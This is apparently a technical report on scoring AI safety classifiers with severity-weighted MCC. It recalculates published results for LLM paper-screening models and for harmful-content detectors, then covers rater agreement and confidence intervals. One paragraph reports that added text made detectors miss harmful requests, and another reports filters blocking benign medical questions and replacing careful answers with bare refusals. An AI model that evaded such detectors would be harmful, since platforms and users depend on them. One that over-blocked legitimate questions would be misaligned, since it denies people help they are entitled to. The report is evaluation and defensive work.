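In one review with 515 relevant papers and 9,180 irrelevant ones, accuracy, MCC and weighted MCC each rank a different classifier first.

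| Model | Relevant papers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC (w = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 | 213 | 0.944 | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 | 331 | 0.943 | 0.481 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 1,743 | 0.817 | 0.401 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 | 7,598 | 0.215 | 0.093 | 0.228 |

GPT-4.1 mini ranks first by MCC but misses 44% of the relevant papers, while GPT-4o misses 6%. GPT-4o overtakes it at a weight of about 3.3. GPT-4.1 nano has the highest recall of the four but keeps most of the irrelevant papers, and it ranks below GPT-4o at every weight (own calculation from the published counts). Giving recall more weight therefore does not always change the order of two models, even when each is better on one class.

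Weighting can also change the best threshold for a single model. Madeyski and colleagues recalculated results for ChatGPT-4 on another review, with 148 relevant papers and 300 irrelevant ones. A stricter threshold missed 35 relevant papers and raised 27 false alarms, while a looser one missed 20 and raised 68. The stricter threshold scored higher on the ordinary MCC (0.68 to 0.61), but the looser one scored higher on the weighted MCC (0.56 to 0.53).

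The 55% figure is the share of reviews in which weighting changed the winner among as many as nine models. A swap between just one pair can change the winner, so the figure does not mean that weighting reverses most comparisons between models. Huotala and colleagues also found that most of the models performed similarly, so modest weights could reorder some of them. When Madeyski and colleagues compared models pair by pair on three biomedical reviews, the order reversed in only 31 of 384 pairs (8.1%), and 28 of those reversals came from a single review. These results show that the winner can change often, but the percentages do not predict how often it would change in moderation.

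A weight in the MCC does not equal the number of irrelevant papers someone would read to find one more relevant paper, though Madeyski and colleagues interpret the median crossover as if it did. They conclude that valuing a missed paper three times as much as wasted screening effort would change the choice of model in most of the reviews where the two measures disagree. In the large review, GPT-4o finds 196 more relevant papers than GPT-4.1 mini and keeps 1,412 more irrelevant ones, about seven for each relevant paper gained. Someone willing to read at most five irrelevant papers to save a relevant one should choose GPT-4.1 mini, yet the weighted MCC with a weight of 5 ranks GPT-4o first (own calculation).

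They also argue that the crossovers support 10 as a cautious default, since all of them fall below 7. This suggests that a weight somewhat above or below 10 would select the same model. It does not show that a missed paper matters ten times as much as a false alarm, and they acknowledge having no independent reason for that number.

Their advice on reading the scores also needs correcting. In the table, the weighted MCC is higher than the ordinary one for all four models, although they tell reviewers to expect it to be lower when the weight is above 1, because misses count for more. A weight of 10 raises weighted prevalence in that review from 0.05 to 0.36, making the classes more balanced. In the ChatGPT-4 example, the same weight raises it from 0.33 to 0.83, and both scores fall (own calculation of the weighted prevalences).

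Madeyski and colleagues recognise that missing a relevant but badly flawed study matters less than missing a rigorous one. The individual weights defined by Cortez and Krishnamoorthy can express that difference, which a single class weight cannot. On harmful content, such weights would usually change both weighted recall and weighted prevalence, but the screening study shows only the effect of weighted prevalence.

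## What do published results for harmful-content detectors show?

Published results include some reversals in how detectors rank, but severity levels alone have changed the order very little. In the one known table that splits detectors' recall by severity, only one of the 21 pairs of detectors can change places, and those two are almost tied. Larger reversals appear on a benchmark of medical questions, where some detectors catch nearly everything harmful and another raises almost no false alarms. None of the papers reports a weighted MCC, so every weighted score in this section is a recalculation.

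### Recall at four levels of severity

In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 988 harmful chatbot responses, with 128 at the mildest of four severity levels, 302 and 299 at the next two, and 259 at the worst. In reply to a question about building a bomb, a mild response might discuss bombings and condemn them, while one of the worst would give usable steps and encourage the attack. The researchers ran seven detectors on the set, including their own, also called BingoGuard.

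The table gives the share of responses that each detector flagged. The last two columns are this report's own calculations from those shares and the number of responses at each level. The weighted column gives successive levels weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

| Detector | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard 8B | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
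| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 76.3% | 87.9% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 72.3% | 83.8% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 58.6% | 69.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% | 52.6% | 62.2% |

Weighting by severity raises every detector's recall by roughly 10 to 13 points, because all seven miss mild responses far more often than severe ones. BingoGuard stays first, ShieldGemma overtakes GPT-4o for second place, and the rest of the order doesn't change.

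Using other severity scales would not change the results much more. As the previous section showed, a detector keeps its lead over another in weighted recall on every scale if it catches at least as many responses as the other at the worst level, at the worst two levels combined, and so on down to the whole set. One detector meets this condition against the other in 20 of the 21 pairs in the table (own calculation). None of the seven detectors resembles the invented Detector A, which caught 95% of mild items and missed 80% of critical ones. Llama Guard 2 comes closest, catching 73% of level 3 responses but only 66% of level 4 responses.

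GPT-4o and ShieldGemma are too close to separate. GPT-4o leads by the equivalent of less than one response with equal weights, while ShieldGemma leads by the equivalent of about three level-4 responses with the doubling weights. The paper's overall figures are 76.5% for GPT-4o and 75.5% for ShieldGemma, but ShieldGemma's figure is about eight responses lower than its level-by-level figures imply. If ShieldGemma caught eight fewer responses at level 4, GPT-4o would keep second place with the doubling weights, but if the eight were at level 1, ShieldGemma would still overtake it (own calculation). The discrepancy for WildGuard is larger, at about 12 responses, but does not affect its rank.

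Yin and colleagues also note that other safety policies may treat level-1 responses, the mildest, as safe, and they left these responses out of the data used to train BingoGuard to separate safe from unsafe responses. A low detection rate at level 1 may therefore reflect a different policy more than a failure to recognise harm. Under a policy that allows level 1, flagging these responses would be a false alarm, and the MCC would be 0.58 for BingoGuard, 0.56 for ShieldGemma and 0.50 for GPT-4o (own calculation). GPT-4o scores lowest because it flags the most level-1 responses.

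This test set contains no benign items under the paper's own labels, so it can't be used to compute an MCC, weighted or not. A tiny difference in false alarms could decide second place. Suppose that 1% of traffic is harmful, with the same mix of severities, and that GPT-4o raises false alarms on 1% of benign items. ShieldGemma would lose its lead in weighted MCC if it raised four more false alarms than GPT-4o per 10,000 benign items (own calculation). That could easily happen, because in the tests by Wu and colleagues, the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

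The detectors in the table are also dated. On the chatbot responses in the same 2026 tests, WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 2 and the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 had F1 scores between 58 and 70 out of 100. YuFeng-XGuard 8B, a newer detector from Alibaba, scored 86. It missed 10.6% of the unsafe responses and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. At those rates, its MCC would be 0.21 on traffic with 1% harmful content, and 0.75 if each harmful item had a weight of 100 (own calculation). Wu and colleagues did not grade severity, so their results cannot show whether newer detectors share the older ones' weakness on mild content.

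### Newer evidence on severity

A detector usually produces a score before it gives a yes-or-no answer. Two papers found that this score often doesn't rise with the severity of the content, so a platform can't count on flagging mainly the worst content just by raising the threshold.

Yin and colleagues looked at the probability that detectors assign to the word "unsafe". For Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the average probability did not rise steadily from level 1 to level 4. They report averages above 0.9 at every level for Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, which is hard to reconcile with how few level-1 responses those two detectors flag. A detector should also give the worse of two responses to the same question a higher probability. Among the 279 test questions with more than one response, Llama Guard 3 got the order wrong for 56, MD-Judge for 70 and BingoGuard for 80. BingoGuard made the most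 errors even though its average probabilities followed severity most closely.

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with culturally sensitive content from Southeast Asia. People had rated each item's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers grouped the items into three equal ranges of severity. Scores from Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma overlapped substantially across the three groups. The paper's own detectors separated the groups more clearly, but the middle group remained hard for all of them. Tasawong and colleagues warn that severely harmful content may get past the older detectors.

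If scores overlap this much, raising the threshold to stop flagging mild content will also let some severe content through. Choosing the threshold by weighted MCC would still change the balance between misses and false alarms but could do little to make a detector catch the worst items first. Tasawong and colleagues publish the scores only as distributions, so readers cannot calculate recall for each group.

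*Poly-Guard* tested whether adding text to harmful requests could make five detectors miss them, using only requests that all five had flagged before the attack. Among requests based on the EU's AI Act, attacks succeeded less often for practices the law bans outright than for less strictly regulated ones. Attacks on WildGuard almost never succeeded for the banned practices. This fits the pattern in BingoGuard's table, where misses are concentrated in milder content. But a legal ban is only a rough measure of harm, and the test can't be used to calculate recall by severity because it excludes requests that any of the detectors missed without an attack.

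Scores differ more between kinds of harm. In *Poly-Guard*'s tests based on Instagram's rules, the 19 detectors had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. A platform that treats impersonation as a grave harm would therefore probably see lower weighted scores than one that gives the most weight to hate speech. Combining all topics within each severity level, as BingoGuard's table does, can hide these gaps.

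Some developers already have the severity levels that a weighted score needs. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector used by the Singapore government that estimates two levels of severity, with discriminatory statements, for example, at the lower level and hate speech at the higher. But the paper's main comparisons reduce the labels to safe or unsafe and report F1. A search in December 2026 found no table from that year that gives both recall by severity and false-positive rates for the same detectors.

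### A reversal on medical questions

The closest substitute is a medical benchmark that reports false alarms as well as recall. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on 1,100 harmful questions they had written and 1,000 benign questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. The harmful questions cover subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal doses, and many are phrased as if they came from a clinician or a forensic scientist.

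Several rates in the paper are inconsistent. The main table gives Llama Guard 3 1B a false-positive rate of 7.4%, but the appendix gives 6.4%. For ShieldGemma 2B, the two figures are 5.3% and 1.3%. The main table also lists ShieldGemma's recall as 98.5%, but the count beside it, 1,044 out of 1,100, works out to 94.9%. Granite Guardian, an IBM detector, has a smaller mismatch of the same kind.

The table below uses the recall percentages and both sets of false-positive rates. It assumes that 1% of questions are harmful. In the last column, each harmful question has a weight of 100 and each benign one has a weight of 1 (own calculation).

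| Detector | Source of false-positive rate | Recall | False-positive rate | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | main table | 98.6% | 7.4% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | appendix | 98.6% | 6.4% | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | main table | 98.5% | 5.3% | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | appendix | 98.5% | 1.3% | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | main table | 97.5% | 3.8% | 0.44 | 0.94 |
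| OpenAI moderation | main table | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI moderation | appendix | 46.0% | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.54 |

When harmful questions are rare, OpenAI's moderation model scores higher than Llama Guard on the ordinary MCC, although it misses more than half of the harmful questions. With a weight of 100 on harmful questions, Llama Guard scores far higher. The two models tie at a weight of 6.2 with the main table's rates and 5.6 with the appendix's. That weight would be about ten times as large if only one question in a thousand were harmful. On the benchmark itself, where 52% of questions are harmful, Llama Guard scores higher even without weights, by 0.92 to 0.53 with the main table's rates (own calculation).

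The main table and the appendix give false-positive rates for one detector that differ by four percentage points, and this inconsistency has not been corrected. Whether weighting changes the top-ranked detector depends on which rate is right. With the main table's rates, OpenAI's model ranks first on the ordinary MCC, but Granite Guardian overtakes it once a harmful question has a weight of just under 3. With the appendix's rate, ShieldGemma ranks first with or without weighting. The inconsistency therefore matters as much here as the decision to use weights.

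If ShieldGemma's recall is 98.5%, it also does better than Llama Guard at almost any plausible weight, because the two catch almost the same number of harmful questions and ShieldGemma raises fewer false alarms. If all harmful questions had the same weight, it would have to be in the thousands for Llama Guard to lead. If the count of 1,044 is correct instead, Llama Guard catches 41 more harmful questions and overtakes ShieldGemma at a weight of about 45 with the main table's false-positive rates, or 140 with the appendix's (own calculation).

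The crossover weight differs from the number of extra false alarms per extra catch, as it did for the paper-screening models in the previous section. At the main table's rates, on 10,000 questions of which 100 are harmful, Llama Guard would catch about 99 harmful questions and block 733 benign ones, while OpenAI's model would catch 46 and block 20. Llama Guard would block between 13 and 14 more benign questions for each additional harmful one it catches (own calculation).

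Those blocked questions may matter too. Li and colleagues' examples of benign questions that Llama Guard blocked include one about drugs that ease breathing distress in dying patients and one about safe sedation in intensive care. If each benign question had a weight of 10 instead of 1, the crossover weight would rise from 6.2 to 62.

### Could the severity of the questions explain the reversal?

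The benchmark labels 451 of its harmful questions critical, 450 high, 162 medium and 37 low. It does not report how many of each the detectors caught, so the totals give limits on their weighted recall but not its exact value.

Suppose the four severity labels, from critical to low, have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. OpenAI's model caught 506 harmful questions. If these were the mildest, they would account for 28% of the harmful weight; if they were the most severe, they would account for 66%. Llama Guard missed 15, which account for at most 2% of the harmful weight. After within-class normalisation, which keeps the weighted prevalence at 1%, OpenAI's model would score at least 0.40 and Llama Guard at most 0.33, using the main table's false-positive rates (own calculation). OpenAI's model would therefore score higher however severe its misses were. Llama Guard could score higher only if the weights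 also raised the harmful share of the total weight.

### Weighting questions by what happens after a miss

The same benchmark contains a more direct measure of harm than its severity labels. Li and colleagues placed each filter in front of several language models and had another language model judge whether the final answers were unsafe. Some models refuse most harmful questions even without a filter. If a filter misses a question that the model then refuses, the miss does little harm. Under the weighting rule given earlier, that question should have almost no weight.

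If each question has a weight of 1 when the unfiltered model answers it unsafely and close to 0 otherwise, weighted recall is the share of unsafe answers that the filter prevents. The table gives the published rates of unsafe answers and, in brackets, our calculation of the share prevented.

| Language model | No filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.6% (0%) | 0.1% (94%) |
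| Med-V1-L3B | 11.0% | 9.9% (10%) | 0.0% (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 18.5% (11%) | 0.1% (over 99%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 22.9% (41%) | 0.1% (over 99%) |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 34.0% (45%) | 0.1% (over 99%) |

OpenAI's filter blocks 46% of the harmful questions but prevents only 11% of Qwen's unsafe answers. Most of the questions it blocks must therefore be ones Qwen would have handled safely anyway. With OpenBioLLM, which answers most harmful questions unsafely, the share of unsafe answers prevented is close to the filter's ordinary recall.

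This can change the ranking even after normalisation. At a prevalence of 1%, with the main table's false-positive rates, Llama Guard would lead OpenAI's model by 0.33 to 0.19 if the detectors were placed in front of Qwen, but OpenAI's model would lead by 0.52 to 0.33 if they were placed in front of Mistral (own calculation). So two platforms could receive identical questions, weight them by the same rule, and still choose different detectors because they run different language models.

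This is the clearest published case of detectors swapping ranks because they miss different things, but it is based on few questions. The difference for Qwen comes from about 24 prevented answers out of 228. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only about 18 answers were unsafe without a filter. The judge agreed with human labels on unsafe answers in 91% of the cases people checked, so some of these counts are probably wrong. With Med-V1, though, the filter also prevented only a tenth of the unsafe answers, so the Qwen result is less likely to be due to chance.

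The calculation also assumes that blocking a harmful question is always a good outcome. Li and colleagues found that the filters replaced useful, cautious answers with bare refusals. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it helped the user without revealing anything dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 96.2 without a filter and 1.3 with Llama Guard. Losing a careful answer could harm someone in distress who asks about an overdose, but a yes-or-no score for the filter would count the block as a success.

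### The same detectors on other tests

Llama Guard 3 1B looks excellent at catching harmful medical questions, but it does very badly on *Poly-Guard*, which covers areas such as social media, finance, law and computer code. In every area, its recall is between 44% and 53% and its F1 is between 46 and 52 out of 100. If half of the items are harmful, as the benchmark intends, a detector that flagged the same share of items at random would have an F1 within about one point of Llama Guard's. Llama Guard's MCC would therefore be close to 0 (own calculation). Weighting all harmful items more heavily would not raise it, because chance-level flagging still scores about 0.

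High recall can hide the same weakness. Of the 19 detectors in *Poly-Guard*, Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall on legal content, at 86.6%. But its F1 is 62.2, slightly below the 63.4 expected from flagging 86.6% of items at random (own calculation). A detector like this could rank first in a table of recall by severity, such as BingoGuard's.

Recall and F1 do not give a reliable false-positive rate for every detector in *Poly-Guard*. On a test set that is half harmful, the false-positive rate should equal 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall. This formula gives a plausible 4% for Granite Guardian 3B on finance, but an impossible 177% for ShieldGemma 2B on computer code. Some published figures may be averages over several categories, or the test sets may not be balanced in every area. The comparison with random flagging is therefore also only approximate, and a full ranking by weighted MCC would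 not be reliable.

ShieldGemma 2B's results vary even more between tests. It catches at least 94.9% of the harmful medical questions, but no more than about 5% of the harmful items in *Poly-Guard*'s social media, finance and law sections. Different instructions or thresholds may account for part of this gap. A platform that wants to use severity weights would need to measure each detector on the kind of content the platform handles, with the settings it plans to use.

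## How far can a severity-weighted ranking be trusted?

A severity-weighted ranking can be trusted if it holds for every reasonable set of weights and the test set contains enough severe cases. In the running example, Detector B's lead over Detector A holds up well across different weights, since B leads whenever a critical item weighs more than three times as much as a mild one. But the lead is vulnerable to sampling error because it depends largely on five critical items.

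### How raters grade severity

Yin and colleagues, who built the BingoGuard benchmark, worked with ethics specialists to choose seven dimensions that affect how harmful a chatbot's response is.

| Dimension | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | educational | meant to cause harm |
| Content | discusses harmful behaviour | gives instructions or encouragement |
| Impact | affects one person | affects a group or society |
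| Context | harmful only in some contexts | harmful in any context |
| Subjectivity | reports facts | gives opinions |
| Attitude | warns against the harm | supports it |
| Graphic detail | absent | present |

From these, Yin and colleagues wrote four levels for each of 11 topics. In the rubric for privacy, level 1 covers educational discussion of past data breaches, and level 2 covers general methods of intrusion. Level 3 includes detailed instructions for spying on someone, and level 4 includes detailed strategies for breaking into a government computer system. Because each topic has its own rubric, level 4 for intellectual property may be less harmful than level 4 for weapons, but a single weight for each level would count them equally.

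LionGuard 2, the Singapore government's detector, has a coarser scale. Tan and colleagues give two levels to four of its six categories. Self-harm, for example, has one level for ideation and another for action or suicide. Insults and violence have no levels, so a vague violent remark and a credible threat would receive the same weight. A text can also belong to several categories, so anyone weighting it would have to decide whether to add the weights or use the largest.

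Both scales grade mainly what a text contains, but people also consider who is affected and how. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 experts, most of them in content policy or moderation, and 12 ordinary social media users. Each participant sorted 20 categories of content by severity and explained the order. From the interviews, the researchers identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity, including the victim's vulnerability, the number of people affected and the urgency of a response. A rater who sees only the text may not know any of these.

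Participants also disagreed about some dimensions, such as whether harm is worse in public or in private. They did not base severity on illegality, whereas LionGuard 2 uses illegality to separate the two levels of misconduct. Scheuerman and colleagues say their framework is not meant to rank or quantify specific harms, so it can help someone write a rubric but does not supply weights.

Context matters just as much in other fields. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, give the example of a patient who once received the chemotherapy drug bleomycin. Even years later, high levels of oxygen during an anaesthetic can cause fatal lung damage, so overlooking the bleomycin in the patient's record could be disastrous. They also warn that there may be little or no past data on how severe errors in critical tasks can be.

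Even with a detailed rubric, raters often choose different levels. Yin and colleagues had six annotators label 200 responses, with at least three labelling each one. Fleiss' kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, was 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises a disagreement more when the levels are further apart, was 0.67. The higher value suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring levels. If the 200 responses had the same mix of levels as the whole test set, two annotators would have chosen the same level about 66% of the time (own calculation).

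Yin and colleagues describe this agreement as moderate to substantial, and comparable to what other benchmarks report for safe-or-unsafe labels. But a disagreement between neighbouring levels can greatly affect the scores once the levels have weights. Suppose A caught the one serious item that B missed, and a second annotator called that item critical. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, B's weighted MCC would fall from 0.94 to 0.85 and A's would rise from 0.49 to 0.53. This one changed label would reduce B's lead from 0.46 to 0.32 (own calculation).

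### From an order to numbers

A severity scale ranks levels of harm but doesn't measure how much worse one level is than another. Weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 both preserve the order of BingoGuard's levels. On BingoGuard's test set, the worst level would account for 39% of the total weight given to harmful examples under the first set of weights and 89% under the second (own calculation).

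The numbers people give for severity depend on how one asks, so asking them does not settle the question. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of content. For a random half of the types, each person named a fine for the person who posted the content, named the amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, and rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale. The two amounts could be any number from zero upwards, and the researchers averaged them to measure severity.

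On the five-point scale, US respondents rated child exploitation imagery worst, at an average of 4.68, and engagement abuse, such as clickbait, mildest, at 2.48, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio between the amounts of money for the same two types was almost 15.

In the running example, the choice of detector depends on which of those ratios is used. If a critical item weighed 1.88 times as much as a mild one, A would lead B by 0.83 to 0.81. If it weighed 14.8 times as much, B would lead A by 0.88 to 0.71. These scores set the weight of a serious item at the geometric mean of the mild and critical weights, but any weight between those two would give the same order (own calculation). The same respondents' answers about the same content could therefore support either detector.

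Neither ratio measures harm directly. A five-point scale cannot produce a ratio above 5, however much worse one type is than another. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the amounts of money twice. They first capped the highest 5% of answers, because some people entered figures such as a fine of $100 quadrillion, and then rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000.

This rescaling keeps the relative distances between answers but changes their ratios. For example, fines of 100, 200 and 1,000 would become 0, about 61,000 and 550,000, so the highest fine would go from five times the middle one to nine times (own calculation). The published ratio of 15 therefore depends partly on how much respondents agreed about which content was mildest.

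The survey gives better evidence about the general shape of a severity scale. In every country, severity rose faster towards the top of the ranking, and a curve with constant percentage growth fitted the averages well. This supports multiplying the weight by a fixed factor from one tier to the next instead of adding a fixed amount. It does not establish what that factor should be, because the fitted curves differ between countries. On those curves, the worst type would be about 2.7 times as severe as the mildest in India and 7.5 times in Vietnam (own calculation).

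Countries also disagreed about the order itself, mainly in the middle, while largely agreeing on the worst and mildest types. The ranks of two types, depictions of self-injury and sexualisation of minors, differed between countries by as many as 45 places out of 66. For 18 types, the highest and lowest ranks were at least 33 places apart. A platform that uses one set of weights worldwide would therefore impose some countries' priorities on others.

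Jiang and colleagues warn against treating users' perceptions as the standard for policy, partly because people who rarely see severe content may be unable to judge its effects. They suggest asking moderators and policy experts the same questions. For setting weights, it would be most useful to ask people for a direct trade-off, such as how many missed insults would be as bad as one missed threat of violence. Asking about all three pairs of tiers would also reveal inconsistent answers. Someone who equates one serious item with 10 mild ones, and one critical item with 10 serious ones, should equate one critical item with 100 mild ones.

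### What a severity weight should leave out

The severity weight of a content type should not include its frequency, even though risk assessments often multiply severity by likelihood. A type that is ten times as common already contributes ten times as many items to a representative test set, so multiplying its weight by its frequency would count the frequency twice. Participants in Scheuerman and colleagues' study kept severity and frequency separate, judging rare content such as child exploitation to be more severe than common content such as spam.

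The weight should include the chance that a missed item will lead to harm. If people act on one threat in 50, the weight of a typical threat should reflect that. For the same reason, harmful questions that a language model would have refused anyway received almost no weight.

Weights should also leave out how hard an item is to detect, because milder items can be harder to detect. All seven detectors on BingoGuard's test set missed the mildest responses most often, so weighting by difficulty would give those responses the most influence. Three of the detectors (Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard) did clearly better at level 3 than at level 4, which Yin and colleagues suspect may reflect an uneven mix of severities in training data. Difficulty weights would also change whenever somebody added a detector to the comparison, even though the harm had not changed.

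### Choosing the weights before seeing the results

An ordered scale allows many sets of weights, so a developer who has seen the results can usually find one that suits their own detector. A's developer could weight critical items at twice the mild weight and B's could weight them at 100 times the mild weight, and both choices would preserve the order of the tiers.

Evaluators should therefore choose a range of weights before they see how the detectors perform. They also need to fix the tier definitions and the weight of benign items, and decide whether to normalise the weights within each class. Afterwards, they can report the crossover weight so readers can check whether it falls inside the range.

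A simple option is to make each tier weigh the same multiple of the tier below it. A and B change places in the ranking at a multiple of about 1.64 (own calculation). If a platform chose a range of 3 to 10, B would lead throughout, with 0.86 to A's 0.75 at a multiple of 3 and 0.94 to A's 0.49 at 10. If the range were 1.5 to 3, the order would change within it, and the platform should report that the ranking depends on the weights.

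Varying the weights does not account for disagreement about which tier an item belongs to, so it is also worth scoring the detectors separately with each annotator's labels. If the detectors' order changes between annotators, the ranking is unreliable however precise the weights are.

### How many cases the score really rests on

Large weights make a test set behave like a smaller one. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

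**effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)**

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would estimate an average as precisely as the weighted items do, if every item's outcome is equally variable. With equal weights, it is the actual number of items. When a few items hold most of the weight, it is not much larger than the number of those items.

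Of the 100 harmful items that A and B screened, 80 are mild, 15 serious and 5 critical. If these are weighted 1, 10 and 100, the weights add up to 730 and their squares to 51,580. The effective sample size is therefore 730² / 51,580, or about 10. The table shows how the effective size changes with the weight scale (own calculation).

| Weights for mild, serious and critical | Critical share of harmful weight | Effective number of harmful items |
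|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5% | 100 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12% | 84 |
| 1, 3, 9 | 26% | 47 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 68% | 10 |
| 1, 100, 10,000 | 97% | 5 |

A recall of 0.90 measured on 100 equally weighted items has a standard error of about 0.03. If steeper weights reduce the effective sample size to 10, the standard error rises to about 0.09. Steeper weights therefore make the estimate less precise, even when they reflect the harm correctly.

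### Confidence intervals for the score

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change on another test set of the same kind. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) gives two ways to calculate one for the ordinary MCC. Both start from the shares of items in the four confusion-matrix cells, which vary between samples in a known way.

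The simpler way is the delta method, which treats the MCC as a straight-line function of those four shares near their observed values. This gives a standard error, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The approximation works poorly for small test sets and high scores, because the interval is symmetric but the MCC cannot exceed 1.

The other method first applies Fisher's transformation, which replaces the MCC with half the natural logarithm of (1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC). This stretches the scale near −1 and 1. One calculates the interval on the stretched scale and then converts its endpoints back to the MCC scale.

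Itaya and colleagues tested both the simple interval and Fisher's on a million simulated samples for each setting. With a prevalence of 0.1, a true MCC of 0.8 and 50 cases, the simple interval contained the true value 86% of the time and Fisher's 94%. With 500 cases, the figures were 94% and 95%. A textbook shortcut for correlations, which assumes normally distributed data, gave intervals that contained the true value only about 58% of the time, even with 10,000 cases.

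For the ordinary MCC, Fisher's method gives A an interval from 0.78 to 0.89 and B one from 0.72 to 0.85 (own calculation).

These formulas are for data in which each case counts once, so they do not apply directly to weights. Entering A's weighted totals as counts would treat 1,000 items as 1,630 and give a standard error of 0.018. Multiplying every weight by 100 would make the standard error ten times smaller without any new data.

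The same delta method does work if each item remains one observation and brings its weight with it. For a random sample of traffic, the result is (own derivation)

**standard error = √[ sum of (weight × b)² ] / total weight**

Here b is the bracketed term from the formula for small changes in weights, T × C − MCC × (T² + C²) / 2. T and C measure how far an item's label and decision are from their weighted averages, in standard deviations. Multiplying every weight by the same number now leaves the standard error unchanged.

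For A, the standard error is 0.127, about seven times the incorrect figure. Fisher's method then gives an interval from 0.20 to 0.70 around the weighted MCC of 0.49. For B, it gives an interval from 0.90 to 0.97 (own calculation).

B's interval is misleadingly narrow. B caught all five critical items, so the formula treats its recall on critical content as exactly 100%. But a detector that catches 55% of critical content would still catch all five about one time in 20. With that recall, B's weighted MCC would be about 0.68, far below the interval (own calculation).

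Small samples are also least informative about detectors that appear to be perfect. When Itaya and colleagues tested Fisher's method on simulated samples of 50 cases, they had to leave out 11% of the samples, mostly because the detector made no errors and the method's transformation is undefined at a correlation of 1.

### Comparing two detectors on the same items

Checking whether the intervals for two detectors' scores overlap is a poor way to tell which detector is better. Detectors that screen the same items often make errors on the same ones, so some of the chance variation in the sample affects both scores alike. A paired comparison accounts for this by calculating an interval for the difference between the scores.

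Itaya and colleagues offer three confidence intervals for the difference between two classifiers' ordinary MCCs. The first applies the delta method directly to the difference. The second combines the Fisher intervals for the two MCCs and allows for the correlation between them. The third applies a version of Fisher's transformation to the difference. The second and third were generally more accurate in small samples.

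They then re-examined a published comparison of programs that identify enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. The test set held 200 enhancers and 200 other sequences, and the paper had concluded that its new program performed well against earlier ones. The paper did not report how often two programs made the same errors, so Itaya and colleagues tried the possible amounts of overlap. Whatever the overlap, the difference between the new program and one rival, EnhancerPred, was not statistically significant. Papers on harmful-content detectors often omit the same information, so readers cannot calculate an exact paired interval.

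For weighted scores, a paired bootstrap is easier than a formula. It estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing new test sets from the existing one. For A and B, the steps are:

1. Draw 80 mild, 15 serious, 5 critical and 900 benign items at random from the corresponding groups, allowing the same item to appear more than once.
2. Keep both detectors' decisions on each item together, calculate both weighted MCCs, and subtract A's from B's.
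3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing within tiers keeps the number of critical items in each sample at five. Drawing from all 1,000 items together would give some samples ten critical items and others none. That variation is relevant if the original test set was a random sample of traffic, but not if its designers fixed the number of items in each tier.

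The interval for B's lead of 0.46 would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 (own approximation). B's lead looks almost certain, because A could match B only if all five critical draws picked the one critical item A caught, which has a chance of about 1 in 3,000.

The ranking is much less certain than the bootstrap result implies, because the bootstrap can only reuse the five critical items in the test set. B caught all five, so it misses no critical items in any of the new samples. A simpler check is to count the critical items on which the detectors disagree. There are four, and B was right about all of them. If the detectors were equally good at catching critical content, all four disagreements would still favour the same detector one time in eight (own calculation).

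A comparison should therefore include the number of disagreements in each tier alongside the bootstrap interval. If every disagreement favours the same detector, there must be at least six for the probability of such a one-sided result by chance to be below 5%. A test set with five critical items cannot meet that standard on critical content alone.

### Building a test set with enough severe cases

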